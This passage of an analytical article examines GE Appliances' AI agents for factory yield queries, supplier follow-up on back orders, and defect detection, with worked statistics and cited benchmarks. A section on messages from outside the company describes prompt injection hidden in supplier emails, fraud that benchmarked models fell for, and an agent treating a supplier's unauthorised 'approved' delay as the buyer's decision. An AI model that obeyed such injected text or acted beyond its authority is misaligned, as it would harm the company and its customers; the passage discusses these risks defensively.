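  ON g.serial_number = t.serial_number
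WHERE t.line = 3
  AND g.part = 'pump seal'
  AND t.test_time >= '2026-11-10 11:00'
  AND t.test_time <  '2026-11-10 15:00'
GROUP BY g.batch;
```

The query takes the first test of each dishwasher on line 3 that afternoon, looks up the dishwasher's pump seal in the part genealogy, and counts dishwashers and leaks for each batch of seals. It returns two rows, one for each batch, because the line happened to use up a leftover box of old seals between 13:30 and 14:30. The table also includes the morning for comparison.

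| Period and seals | Dishwashers built | Leaks at first test | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 to 11:00, old batch | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| After 11:00, old batch | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| After 11:00, new batch | 300 | 39 | 13% |

The leaks almost stopped when the factory went back to the old seals, and they resumed when it used the new ones again. They also continued after another worker took over the station at 13:00. The new seals are now by far the more likely cause. The database can't show whether they are too thin or too stiff, so the team still has to measure a few, but it can start within minutes.

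### How the answer can go wrong

The model can easily choose the wrong table. Brilliant Factory's boards at Decatur displayed assembly yield, quality and test yields in 2019, so a question about "yield" already had several possible answers there. In the example, suppose the model used a table of final results instead of first tests, and the repair bay had fixed 40 of the 48 failed dishwashers by the end of the shift. The afternoon's yield would come out at 98%, hiding the problem. If the query left out the line that selects pump seals, and the genealogy listed 30 parts for each dishwasher, a simple count would return 12,000 dishwashers instead of 400.

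Queries can also get times wrong. Decatur is an hour behind Louisville, so a query that uses the wrong city's time would mix an hour of good production with the bad and make the drop look smaller. The dishwasher plant runs three shifts a day, and a query for "last night" that covers only one date could miss the part of the shift before or after midnight.

A misspelled column name normally produces an error message, but a wrong table or time window produces a believable number. The model may also mistake missing data for a fall in production, for example if the test equipment loses its connection for an hour and its results never reach the database.

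When the model explains the result, it may report a coincidence as a cause. In the example, the worker and the seals both changed at 11:00. An agent that looked only at staffing could correctly report that leaks rose when a certain worker took over, and most readers would blame the worker. Vibbert described a real version of this problem to Weber. Workers at the dishwasher plant change stations every two hours, and afterwards the screwdrivers sometimes record low torque or a bad angle. The cause is sometimes the operator and sometimes the tool, the screw or the part.

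The danger grows with the amount of data. M4S News describes the AI correlating thousands of simultaneous signals to find anomalies. If an agent compares a drop in yield with 1,000 unrelated signals and reports every match that would arise by chance 1% of the time, it will report about ten false causes. An experienced engineer would quickly dismiss most of them, but the company is promoting these tools for people without specialist support, who are also less likely to notice a bad query.

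Some precautions are fairly simple. A company can define "yield" once, in a query that a data specialist has checked, and have the model use that definition every time. Each answer can list the table and hours of data used, so that a supervisor who knows the line stopped early on Friday can catch a mistake. An agent can also describe a cause as suspected and suggest a test, such as running 50 dishwashers with the old seals.

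GE Appliances could test its agents on past shifts. Its plants must have records of many bad shifts for which the team eventually established the cause. The company could give an agent only the data available at the time and count how often it names the right cause. The test should also include shifts in which nothing went wrong, because an agent that always names a cause would score well on the bad shifts but send mechanics to look for faults that don't exist on the others. GE Appliances has not published results from such a test, or any other error rate for the agents that read its production data.

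## The 25% cut in back orders

The Supplier Collaboration Agent is the only agent for which GE Appliances has published a numerical result, a 25% reduction in back orders. Its input is less reliable than the factory agents' because it reads messages from other companies, which can be late, vague or wrong.

### Why the figure is probably about spare parts

The 25% cut is probably in back orders for service parts rather than for new refrigerators or ranges. GE Appliances gives the figure straight after describing its Parts team, which handles 27 million parts and accessories a year. The agent deals with more than 600 suppliers, while the Parts team has 700 and the whole company has over 6,500 in the United States alone, according to The Independent's *GE Appliances bolsters ties with US suppliers as it moves production*. The 600 are therefore probably most of the Parts team's suppliers. Okafor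 (2026) understood the claim the same way in *GE Appliances Puts 800 AI Agents to Work in Its Factories*, an article for repair technicians.

Service parts are hard to keep in stock. A factory can work out next week's need for door gaskets from its production schedule, but demand for service parts depends on when appliances break, which is harder to predict. When a model goes out of production, the supplier loses the factory's large, regular orders and gets small, irregular ones instead. GE Appliances still keeps parts available for at least seven years, so the Parts team often has to buy parts that suppliers may have little interest in making.

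A missing part can leave a customer without an appliance for a long time. Elliott's 2023 consumer-advice column *Do I have to wait two months for a repair?* describes an Arkansas woman whose new $800 GE range had no insulation in its door. The glass shattered on the 13th day, and two months later she still had no oven because the insulation was on back order. In Elliott's *My GE washer flooded my home*, a company representative told the owner of a washer with a faulty water valve that there was no way to speed up the replacement. These two complaints show why a shorter wait would matter to customers, though not how common such waits were.

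### What the agent probably does

GE Appliances has not made clear whether the agent's "order status inquiries" are suppliers' questions about orders or the company's questions to suppliers about when parts will arrive. The second is more likely, because answering suppliers' questions would save staff time but would rarely bring a part in sooner.

Microsoft sells a similar product, the Supplier Communications Agent, and documents it in much more detail. The table compares the evidence about GE Appliances with Microsoft's overview of the product and the steps in its *Review and apply purchase order changes received in vendor emails*.

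| Step | Microsoft's product | GE Appliances' agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about an order | Writes to suppliers that have not confirmed an order or are late | Probably the "order status inquiries" |
| Read the reply | Sorts it as a confirmation, a change request, a rejection or something else | Inferred |
| Find the order | Compares the quantity, price and delivery date in the message with the purchase order | Inferred |
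| Update the record | Proposes changes for a person to accept | Inferred, and it may not need approval |
| Pass on problems | Shows staff the original email beside the proposed changes | Inferred from the claim that staff have more time for other work |

Microsoft lets the buyer choose whether the agent sends its questions immediately or saves them as drafts for a person to check. Microsoft also says a language model is useful here because even companies that exchange orders through electronic data interchange, in which computers swap messages in a fixed format, still do much of this work by email. A supplier might write, "600 on Friday, the rest when we get more resin." A simple script could pick out "Friday" and record the whole order as arriving then.

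If a supplier writes "cassettes" for what the buyer calls "cartons", Microsoft's agent may report a change where there is none, until someone teaches it that the words mean the same thing. The agent can read PDF attachments but not Word or Excel files, so it couldn't read a delivery schedule sent as an Excel spreadsheet.

*Flowr* (2026) goes further, proposing a system for supermarket chains in which one agent works out how much to buy and drafts the purchase order. A second agent sends the order to the supplier and gets it confirmed, while a person reviews it. GE Appliances has not claimed that its own agent does this.

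### How a question can bring a part in sooner

Suppose the Parts team has ordered 2,000 pumps for 1 March and has enough in stock to last until 5 March. On 10 February the supplier realises that a shortage of motors will delay the pumps until 25 March. If nobody asks the supplier until the delivery fails to arrive, the team has four days to avoid running out. If the agent asks on 10 February, the team has more than three weeks. It could get the supplier to send 300 pumps early, pay for air freight or find another source. Perhaps no customer would have to wait.

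People can ask such questions too, but they don't have time to ask every supplier. At five minutes per supplier, asking 600 suppliers about their orders once a week would take 50 hours. A busy team would probably follow up on the biggest orders and leave the others until a customer complained. An agent can ask about all of them, which leaves staff more time to negotiate over the pumps.

Small improvements in delivery can also have a large effect. Lecture material from NTNU, a Norwegian technical university, sets out a standard model of spare parts. In a simple version, a warehouse starts with *s* pumps and orders a replacement each time it sells one. If *X* replacements are on their way, customers are waiting for *X* − *s* pumps, or none if *X* is no larger than *s*. When sales are random, *X* follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of random events, with an average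 equal to the sales rate times the supply time.

If the warehouse sells two pumps a week, waits five weeks for each replacement and starts with 12, *X* averages 10 and customers are waiting for 0.53 pumps on average. Cutting the supply time by 5%, or less than two days, lowers this to 0.39, a fall of about 26%. Most back orders in this model come from weeks when sales happen to run a little ahead of supply, so slightly faster supply prevents many of them. GE Appliances' parts won't all behave like this pump, but the agent would not need to shorten supply times dramatically to cut back orders by 25%.

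The agent can't do much about a supplier that has no spare capacity or has scrapped the mould for a discontinued part. Questioning suppliers more often may just move GE Appliances ahead of their other customers in the queue. Faster delivery can also cost more, and the 25% figure doesn't show how much the company spent on air freight.

Some of the reduction could also come from correcting records. An agent that checks every order will find deliveries that nobody recorded and orders under part numbers that have since been replaced. Closing those entries gives planners accurate records and lowers the number of back orders, but it doesn't get parts to anyone sooner.

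### What "25% fewer" could mean

GE Appliances could have counted the back orders open on a given day, or the new ones in a month. Little's law connects the two. John Little proved it in 1961, as Little (2011) recalled in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, and it is usually written as

*L* = *λW*

Here *L* is the average number of back orders outstanding, *λ* is the number of new ones per day, and *W* is the average wait in days. The law holds for long-run averages, whatever causes the shortages.

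If 2% of the 27 million parts, or 540,000 a year, go on back order, there are about 1,480 new back orders a day. If the average wait is 20 days, about 29,600 are outstanding at any time. The table shows three ways the company could then report a 25% fall.

| Situation | New back orders a year | Average wait | Outstanding at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 540,000 | 20 days | 29,600 |
| Every wait is a quarter shorter | 540,000 | 15 days | 22,200 |
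| A quarter fewer parts run out | 405,000 | 20 days | 22,200 |
| Only the 135,000 shortest waits, of 2 days each, disappear | 405,000 | 26 days | 28,800 |

If every wait gets shorter, the same number of customers wait, but each gets the part five days sooner. If fewer parts run out, there are 135,000 fewer back orders a year. If only the two-day waits disappear, the number of new back orders still falls by 25%, but the number outstanding falls by less than 3%, and the customers with the longest waits, like the woman without an oven for two months, wait just as long as before.

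An agent that warns of late deliveries could plausibly produce any of these patterns. It might mostly prevent short waits, because a two-day delay is easier to fix than a two-month one. The company might also be counting orders rather than parts, or only back orders older than 30 days. An outsider judging the improvement would need at least the number of new back orders, the average wait and the share of customers waiting more than a month, both before and after the agent was introduced.

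### Whether the agent caused the fall

GE Appliances' claim that the agent led to the reduction depends on all of the following being true.

1. Back orders really fell by 25%. The company has no obvious reason to invent the number, but with no published baseline, dates or counting rule, the fall could be just the difference between a bad month and a good one.
2. The fall began after the agent started work. GE Appliances introduced the agent at some point in 2025 and published the figure in April 2026. Okafor places the whole reduction in 2025, but the company gave no such period. If back orders had already been falling by 2% a month as earlier shortages eased, they would have dropped by 25% in 14 months with no agent at all.
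3. The agent gave staff earlier warning of delays. This is quite likely, since software can ask more suppliers more often than people can. It still depends on suppliers answering promptly and honestly, and the company has not said how many do.
4. Staff used the warnings to get parts sooner. They may have done so for some orders and merely corrected the records for others.
5. Nothing else explains the fall. US tariffs changed during 2025, and demand for parts and the performance of suppliers may have changed too. The company had also increased its number of US suppliers by 58% since 2019, and one of its vice presidents, Lee Lagomarcino, gave shorter lead times as a benefit of buying locally. Companies also tend to tackle a problem when it is at its worst, and it often eases somewhat afterwards whatever they do.

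The agent probably helped reduce back orders, because the mechanism makes sense and doesn't require unusual technical ability, but crediting it with the entire 25% cut is much harder to justify.

The company may already have the data for a better test of the agent's effect. If the 600 suppliers are among the Parts team's 700, about 100 have been working without the agent. Suppose back orders fell by 25% at the suppliers with the agent and by 15% at the others. The 15% would be a rough estimate of the drop that would have happened anyway, so the agent would account for about 10 percentage points.

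That comparison has two weaknesses. The remaining 100 may be unusual, for example because they are very small or rarely get orders. Staff freed from routine emails by the agent may also spend more time on those 100, which would improve the results for that group and make the agent look less useful than it is.

Choosing suppliers at random would deal with the first weakness. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a similar test at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, which randomly divided 5,940 new customer-service employees into a group with an AI assistant and a group without it. The employees handled about 2.56 million chats during the four-week test, and everyone got the assistant the day after it ended. GE Appliances could likewise have started with 300 randomly chosen suppliers and added the others two months later, although it would probably have needed a longer test than Alibaba's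 because deliveries are slow.

### Tests of similar agents

The closest published result from a working company comes from JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer. *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported that an agent for planners cut weekly data processing and analysis time by about 40% and raised stock fulfilment by roughly 2–3%. Several of the researchers work for JD.com, and the paper compares fulfilment with its previous level rather than with a group that had no agent.

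A 2–3% gain in fulfilment rate may be similar in size to a 25% cut in back orders. If a company raises the share of orders it fills from stock from 92% to 94%, its fulfilment rate goes up by about 2%, while the share it can't fill drops from 8% to 6%, a 25% fall. JD.com's agent does different work from GE Appliances' agents, so its result doesn't confirm the 25% figure, but it makes a fall of that size less surprising.

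Language models can make mistakes when looking up orders. *SupChain-Bench* (Guan, Liu and Cao, 2026) tested models on investigating orders and cancellations in a simulated database, sometimes in more than 30 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 35.71% when it had to work out the procedure itself and 84.69% when it had written instructions. GPT-4o's score fell slightly with the instructions, from 20.40% to 16.32%. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best models perform now. Clear procedures probably still help, particularly with company rules that a model can't guess.

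Models are also fairly good at detecting missing orders. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,320 inventory problems, including some in which an order never arrived. A standard formula kept counting the lost stock as on its way, while the models could often detect that something was wrong. When a model was given the formula's recommendation and could override it, the combination scored 21% higher than the formula alone.

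Letting people make the final decision improved the results further. In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, those who decided after seeing the model's advice scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.482 for the model and formula alone. The participants were especially useful when the model had missed a lost order. This supports having the agent do the routine checking and staff decide what to do about the problems it finds.

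Agents that place orders are riskier than agents that only ask about them. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had agents play the Beer Game, a classic exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order. The best set of agents cut costs by up to 80% compared with teams of students. But the agents could make very different decisions in identical games, and one erratic order disrupted everyone further up the chain. A fixed budget helped by stopping agents from panic-buying after a shortage. GE Appliances would need a similar limit if it let its supplier agent place orders.

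Suppliers may also treat a machine differently from a person. For *AI and Procurement*, Cui, Li and Zhang (2022) worked with a Chinese trading company that asked suppliers for prices through either a chatbot or human buyers. Emory Business' *If we deploy automation without thinking strategically about intelligence* reports that the chatbot got an average discount of 18.01%, while female buyers got 19.15% and male buyers 20.96%. When the chatbot mentioned that an algorithm was choosing suppliers by price, its discount rose to 22.57%.

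Those were requests for prices, but a supplier might similarly put less effort into answering an automated question about a late order. The agent's tone may also matter. In the *Brave new procurement deals* experiments, a competitive chatbot negotiated bigger discounts, but people playing the supplier trusted a collaborative one more. Trust probably matters more than toughness for order status, because the agent needs suppliers to admit early that they are running late.

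### Messages from outside the company

The most ordinary danger is that the agent misunderstands an honest message. If a supplier writes that the pumps "will ship once the motors arrive" and the agent records them as about to ship, the order will appear to be on schedule and nobody will follow up, which would prolong the back order.

Dishonest messages can do more damage. A fraudster could pose as a supplier and ask for payment to a new bank account, or claim that a missing shipment has already left. An attacker could also hide instructions in a message, a technique called prompt injection that Google's Agent Gateway screens for. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and the supplier's message as text and can confuse the two.

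Even strong models can be bad at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 models ran online shops for a simulated year and bought from a pool of 576 suppliers, 152 of them fraudulent. Every model lost money to fraud, from 0.12% of its order spending for Claude Opus 4.7 to 20.11% for Qwen3.5-Plus. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most profit but still sent 18.48% of its spending to fraudulent suppliers. The shares varied a lot between runs, and GE Appliances presumably knows its suppliers much better than these models knew theirs. But the results are a good reason not to let a supplier agent approve payments just because it does the rest of its job well.

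A common precaution is to tell the model how to treat outside text. For a document-checking task, *IndustryLLM* (2026) tells the model to treat the source as "content to inspect, not as instructions". This is sensible, but a model can fail to follow the instruction, so the surrounding software should enforce firm limits. For example, it could let the agent change an expected delivery date but give it no access to prices, bank details or delivery addresses.

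The agent also has to know who is authorised to make each decision. A purchasing test in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes a supplier's recommendation, marked "approved", to allow 13 days for delivery. The buyer never authorised the delay, so the agent should not treat the recommendation as the buyer's decision. A supplier agent could easily face the same problem when a supplier announces a later date as though GE Appliances had already agreed to it.

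According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the usual protections around purchasing agents are approval rules, databases for checking costs, procedures for escalating difficult cases, and human sign-off. When an email asks to change a supplier's bank details, someone should also call the supplier on a number the company already has, since the number in the email may belong to a fraudster. Staff could also phone a few suppliers each week about orders the agent has marked as on time, because if the agent is wrong, nobody has a reason to check the order again until the part fails to arrive.

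## The claim of faster defect detection

The September news reported two results, a cut in back orders and faster defect detection, but only the first has a number. The coverage also blurs two systems that do different jobs. The Quality Insights Assistant searches feedback from customers who already own an appliance. The cameras and sensors at the Roper plant in LaFayette, Georgia, inspect ovens while they are still on the assembly line.

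Marcia Brey was talking about the Quality Insights Assistant when she said in an April release that "we can catch defects sooner". GE Appliances did not mention cameras in that release, and NPR did not mention the assistant in its report from Roper. PYMNTS combined the two by writing that the rollout reaches "beyond spotting defects on a line", as if the agents were already spotting defects there.

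No published source links the Roper cameras to the 800 agents. Any link is probably indirect. M4S News lists quality checks among the signals that the company's AI correlates, so an agent may well read the cameras' results and put them in a shift summary, but the cameras would still find a wrong gasket without the agent.

### Finding defects in customer feedback

GE Appliances built the Quality Insights Assistant with Gemini Enterprise to replace manual reviews of feedback. Brey says it helps teams "identify visual patterns faster from customer feedback", which is ambiguous. PYMNTS took this to mean that the tool scans photos, while Assembly Magazine wrote that it analyses "visual defect patterns". It could even mean patterns that people see in a chart of written complaints. Photos are the most natural reading, especially since Brey runs logistics, where a picture of a dented refrigerator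 is the obvious evidence of a bad delivery.

The company has not explained how the tool works, but the first step is almost certainly to sort the feedback. Google Cloud describes a similar system at the toy company Mattel, which used Gemini models that can handle both text and images to classify consumer feedback and judge its tone. For an oven, one customer might write "door won't shut", another "heat coming out at the top", and a third might send only a photo of a crooked door. A keyword search would miss the connection, but a model that can interpret both words and pictures could group all three.

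The next step is to decide whether the group is unusually large. Suppose one model of oven averages four door complaints a week, arriving at random. By chance alone, eight or more would arrive in about one week in 20, and 12 or more in fewer than one week in 1,000. If the tool watches 500 such groups and raises an alert at eight complaints, it will produce about 25 false alerts a week. Raising the threshold to 12 would cut that to about one every two weeks, but more customers would have to complain about a real defect before anyone looked into it.

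The team then has to trace the complaints to a cause, using serial numbers and part genealogy to compare batches. A fair comparison uses each batch's complaint rate after the same time in use, because larger batches get more complaints and older ovens have had longer to break. If the crooked doors mostly have hinges from one batch, engineers can measure some of those hinges and ask the supplier what changed.

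The fix depends on the cause. The company might redesign a weak hinge, correct how workers install a sound one, or add padding to the box if the doors bend in transit. The assistant can point to the problem, but GE Appliances has not claimed that the assistant makes any of these changes.

AI can shorten only part of the wait for a fix. Suppose a plant that makes 2,000 ovens a day starts using bad hinges. The ovens take four weeks to reach customers, the hinges take another four to loosen, and enough complaints to show a pattern arrive two weeks after that. A tool that reads feedback daily can't shorten those ten weeks, but it might detect the pattern in week 10, while a team that reviews feedback by hand might notice it in week 13. Three weeks is 15 working days, so the plant would make 30,000 fewer ovens with bad hinges.

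GE Appliances does give one result, saying the tool has uncovered "millions of dollars in improvement opportunities". The company has identified these savings but may not have made them. If the tool shows that dented refrigerators cost $2 million a year, the company has found a $2 million opportunity but saves nothing until it changes the packaging. It will then save less than $2 million, because better packaging costs money and won't prevent every dent. The opportunities also cover "customer logistics and internal operations", so some may have nothing to do with defects.

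### Finding defects on the line at Roper

The Roper cameras stop part of the line when they find a mistake, but NPR does not explain how they recognise one. In most systems of this kind, a fixed camera photographs each product at the same point under the same light, and software trained on earlier pictures checks the new one for mistakes.

One common way to train the software is to give it labelled pictures of good and bad units until it can tell them apart. This works well for detecting a wrong gasket, because the plant knows which gaskets it uses and can photograph all of them. It works less well for rare faults, because a good factory may produce only a few examples a year, and there are no pictures of faults that haven't happened yet.

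The alternative, called anomaly detection, uses only pictures of good units. The software learns how much good ovens vary, then scores each new picture by how far it falls outside that range and raises an alarm if the score passes a limit. It can catch a fault that nobody predicted, but it may also flag a harmless reflection or a gasket in a slightly different shade of grey.

The software also needs to identify the model of each range it inspects. IndustryWeek reports that Roper's two new 500-foot lines can each build gas, electric and induction ranges, so a part that is right for one range may be wrong for the next. The usual solution is to scan a barcode or serial number, then load the standard for that model.

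When the system raises an alarm, someone has to go to the station, check whether the fault is real, correct it and restart the line. Stopping the line makes the fault easier to fix. A worker can replace a gasket quickly while the oven door is open in front of them, but once the oven is complete, replacing the gasket means sending the oven to the repair bay and taking it apart.

Cameras can't detect every defect, and Roper has other ways to prevent or catch mistakes. *GE leans into Lean manufacturing as its high-tech assembly line strategy* (Scimeca, August 2025), published eight months before the Google announcement, described metrology equipment there that measures how precisely parts fit together. Luther Ingram, the plant's manager, also told IndustryWeek about "interlocking DC guns". These are presumably electric screwdrivers that keep an oven from moving on until its screws are properly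 tight, which would be hard to judge from a picture.

It is difficult to know how much the cameras improve quality, because Roper redesigned a range that was more than 30 years old and rebuilt its assembly lines at the same time. Bill Good told IndustryWeek that robots maintain a level of precision that people lose as they tire over an eight-hour shift. If fewer faulty ovens now leave the plant, the reason may partly be that robots make fewer mistakes or that the redesigned range is easier to assemble.

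GE Appliances' interest in inspection extends beyond Roper. IndustryWeek's tags for Scimeca's November 2026 article on the virtual maker space include computer vision inspection, 3D imaging and leak detection. That suggests employees are applying AI to inspection as well as paperwork, though the tags don't show whether a project is an experiment or in daily use. 3D imaging captures a surface's height as well as its appearance, so it can find defects that an ordinary photo might miss, such as a shallow dent or a part that sits two millimetres too high.

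To detect leaks, a machine usually fills a sealed part with air and checks for a drop in pressure. GE Appliances' new water filter line in Kentucky tests every filter for air leaks, according to Digital Media Net, though this may be unrelated to the project in the November article. A basic leak test needs only a pressure sensor and a limit on how far the pressure can drop. AI could help by distinguishing a real leak from a pressure drop caused by a temperature change, or by estimating the leak's location from the shape of the pressure curve.

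### What "faster" and "better" would mean

Testing whether detection is "faster" requires knowing the time from the first defective unit to detection. That could be seconds for a camera and months for customer feedback, so a single figure for both systems would mean very little. Testing whether it is "better" requires knowing the share of defective units that the system passes and the share of good units that it wrongly flags. GE Appliances has not published any of these measures for either system.

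False alarms matter more than their rate suggests, because most units are good. Suppose a plant makes 2,000 ovens a day and 1% of them are defective. Its cameras catch 95% of the defective ovens and wrongly flag 2% of the good ones. Of the 20 defective ovens, the cameras catch 19 and miss one. Of the 1,980 good ovens, they flag about 40. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.32

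so about two alarms in three are false. If each false alarm stops part of the line for two minutes, the stops add up to 80 minutes a day, and Good estimates that halting a line can cost $300 to $500 a minute. Staff may also start to ignore the alarms, as they can with motor warnings.

The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumed conditions | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Defects missed a day | Share of alarms that are real |
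|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% defective, 95% caught, 2% false alarms | 19 | 40 | 1 | 32% |
| More sensitive limit: 99% caught, 5% false alarms | 19.8 | 99 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Better cameras: 95% caught, 0.2% false alarms | 19 | 4 | 1 | 83% |
| Better factory: 0.1% defective, 95% caught, 2% false alarms | 1.9 | 40 | 0.1 | 5% |

The last row shows a problem for a plant that is trying to eliminate mistakes. As defects become rarer, the number of false alarms stays about the same, so each alarm is less likely to indicate a real defect. To keep its alarms as reliable, the plant has to reduce the cameras' false alarms as its assembly improves.

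Small error rates in individual checks can also add up to a 2% false-alarm rate. If the cameras check 20 features on each oven, and each check wrongly fails one good oven in 1,000, about 2% of good ovens will trigger at least one alarm.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. The cameras in the first row classify about 98% of ovens correctly, but a broken camera that never raised an alarm would classify 99% correctly, because 99% of the ovens are good.

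Other manufacturers publish more specific figures. GE Aerospace, now a separate company, makes jet engines and inspects them from the inside with a borescope, a small camera on a flexible tube. *GE Aerospace, Waygate Technologies to Deliver new AI-assisted Commercial Jet Engine Borescope* (Alhart, 2024) reports that a new AI model raised detection rates by about 34% and cut false alerts by more than 13% compared with an earlier version.

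Even those figures leave out the original detection rate. If the 34% is a relative increase, the earlier version can't have caught more than about 75% of defects, since the new one can't catch more than 100%. But Alhart covers both detections and false alarms, which matters because making an alarm more sensitive can raise the detection rate at the expense of more false alarms. If Roper published a similar pair of figures, outsiders would learn much more than they can from the word "sooner".

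### Specialised vision models and language models

Research on visual inspection gives some idea of what kind of AI suits each job. A standard test is *MVTec AD* (Bergmann and colleagues, 2019), a collection of 5,354 images of 15 kinds of objects and materials, such as bottles, screws and leather. The software trains only on images of good items and then has to find defective items in new images.

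Specialised models do extremely well on tests of defect detection. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth and colleagues, 2022) introduced PatchCore, which cuts pictures of good items into small patches and stores numerical descriptions of a representative selection. It then compares each patch of a new picture with the closest stored patch and treats those without a close match as suspicious. PatchCore scored up to 99.6%, meaning that when given one defective and one good item, it rates the defective one as more suspicious 99.6% of the time.

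PatchCore's score measures how well it ranks pictures, but a factory has to choose one cutoff and accept the resulting false alarms, so the score doesn't mean the software would make only 0.4% errors there. The test pictures are also tidier than those from many production lines. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram and colleagues, 2025) added harder conditions, including changes in lighting and transparent or overlapping objects, in more than 8,000 images. The best methods averaged below 60% on a measure of how well they located the defects. That percentage isn't directly comparable with PatchCore's because it measures something different, but performance did drop on the harder pictures.

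Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, did less well when researchers first tested them thoroughly. *MMAD* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 industrial images, including whether an item had a defect, its type and its location. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest, averaging 74.9%, which the researchers considered far short of what industry needs. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and current models are much stronger, so the score is a poor guide to what a language model could do at Roper today.

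Specialised models still have advantages on a production line. They can be small enough to run on a computer beside the camera, and they return a result in a fraction of a second. They also suit a gasket check, which mostly involves repeating one narrow comparison thousands of times a day. A language model is more useful when the input varies a lot, as customers' complaints and photos do, or when someone wants an explanation in words. The sensible arrangement would be specialised vision models for the cameras and a language model for the Quality Insights Assistant. GE Appliances has confirmed that the assistant uses a language model, but not that the cameras use specialised vision models.

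### What quicker fixes mean for repair technicians

Okafor, a refrigeration technician and instructor, expects faster detection to bring earlier service bulletins, which tell technicians about a known fault and the serial numbers it affects. At present, technicians may see the same puzzling failure several times before they realise that the appliances were all made within the same few weeks. An early bulletin would spare them that and spare customers some repeat visits.

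But Okafor also expects more running changes, in which a manufacturer alters a part during production and keeps the same model number. Two ovens with identical labels could then contain different control boards. A technician who finds that the newer oven's board doesn't match the technical sheet may think the board is faulty and order a replacement, when it is the company's fix for an earlier problem. For GE appliances built in the last year or two, Okafor advises checking the service bulletins before concluding that the board is faulty, since documentation has historically lagged behind such changes.

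This is a prediction, and Okafor gives no count of part changes before or after GE Appliances adopted the agents. The effect would come mostly from customer feedback, not the cameras. When a camera at Roper detects the wrong gasket, a worker fits the right one and the design stays the same, but the company may introduce a new gasket if it learns from complaints that the right one wears out too soon.

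Each such change creates work elsewhere in the company. The cameras need new reference pictures, or they will stop the line for ovens with the improved gasket. If the old and new parts aren't interchangeable, the Parts team has to stock both for years. Technicians need to know which version an oven has, and with a lookup by serial number they could check before leaving for the customer's house. Brilliant Factory's part genealogy should already hold most of the information that lookup would need.

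## What the gains are worth and what other manufacturers have found

GE Appliances has not published what its agents cost or how much money they have saved. The only dollar figure in the April release is "millions of dollars" of improvement opportunities. In interviews, Bill Good has estimated what a stopped line costs and what small gains in output are worth. His estimates show roughly how much the agents would have to achieve to pay for themselves.

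### What a percentage point is worth

Good told NPR in September 2026 that halting one assembly line can cost $300 to $500 a minute, and that the company saves $1.5 million to $2 million a year for each percentage point of improvement. In March he had told Moore that 1% of lost output at one of the plants equals $1.5 million a year. NPR's wording suggests that its figure covers the whole company, while the March figure is for a single plant. The company has nine major plants, so its total savings could be much larger if the figure applies to each plant.

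Suppose a line runs 4,000 hours a year, or two eight-hour shifts a day for 250 days. One percent of that time is 2,400 minutes, worth $720,000 to $1.2 million at $300 to $500 per minute. The table shows the same calculation for other schedules.

| Assumed schedule | 1% of running time | At $300 a minute | At $500 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line, one shift (2,000 hours) | 1,200 minutes | $360,000 | $600,000 |
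| One line, two shifts (4,000 hours) | 2,400 minutes | $720,000 | $1.2 million |
| One line, three shifts (6,000 hours) | 3,600 minutes | $1.08 million | $1.8 million |
| Two lines, two shifts each | 4,800 minutes | $1.44 million | $2.4 million |

The estimate for a plant with one line on three shifts, or two lines on two shifts, is close to Good's $1.5 million to $2 million. If that amount covered all nine plants, each plant's share would be at most $222,000, or 741 minutes at $300 a minute. That would be 1% of a plant's year only if the plant had a single line running about 1,235 hours, well short of a year of one full shift. NPR's figure is therefore almost certainly for one plant as well.

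Roper manager Tony Gabbert told NPR that the plant is aiming for 100 rather than 97 on a performance metric that the article doesn't name. If Good's estimate applies to that metric, the last three points are worth $4.5 million to $6 million a year at one plant. A plant already at 97 couldn't gain much more than that by improving the metric, even with better AI.

Good has not explained what goes into the cost of a stopped minute. Some of it must be wages, which come to $100 a minute if 150 people who cost $40 an hour each have to wait. The rest is presumably profit on appliances the line didn't build, which is a real loss only if the company could have sold them and can't make them later. A plant that catches up on Saturday loses only the cost of the overtime, and a plant with weak orders may lose even less, so Good's estimates probably fit a busy plant best.

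### The costs GE Appliances has not published

Return on investment is the gain minus the cost, divided by the cost. The agents' cost would include Gemini Enterprise licences and charges for using the models, which usually rise with the amount of text the agents read and write. It would also include the work of connecting and cleaning data, the time employees spend building and checking agents, and the damage from wrong answers.

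*The state of AI in 2026*, an annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that about one in five respondents worked for an organisation that had limited its use of AI because of running costs (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). The price of processing a given amount of text has fallen, but the amount of text processed has grown faster.

The agents would cost roughly $3.9 million in the first year under the following assumptions. If 5,000 GE Appliances employees have licences at $30 a month, the licences would cost $1.8 million a year. If each of the 800 agents takes 20 hours to build and two hours a month to maintain, the work would take 35,200 hours in the first year and cost $2.1 million at $60 an hour. To cover the total, output would have to rise by 2 to 2.6 points at one plant, or by less than 0.3 points at all nine.

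These prices and hours are guesses, and the calculation leaves out the costs of model use, data work and errors. Even so, the agents could plausibly pay for themselves with a gain too small for outsiders to notice. The company might struggle to notice it too, because a plant's monthly output can easily vary by more than 0.3% for other reasons.

Errors could change the result completely. The hypothetical camera system with a 2% false-alarm rate caused 80 minutes of needless stops a day. If each stop halted a whole line, they would cost $24,000 to $40,000 a day, or $6 million to $10 million over 250 working days.

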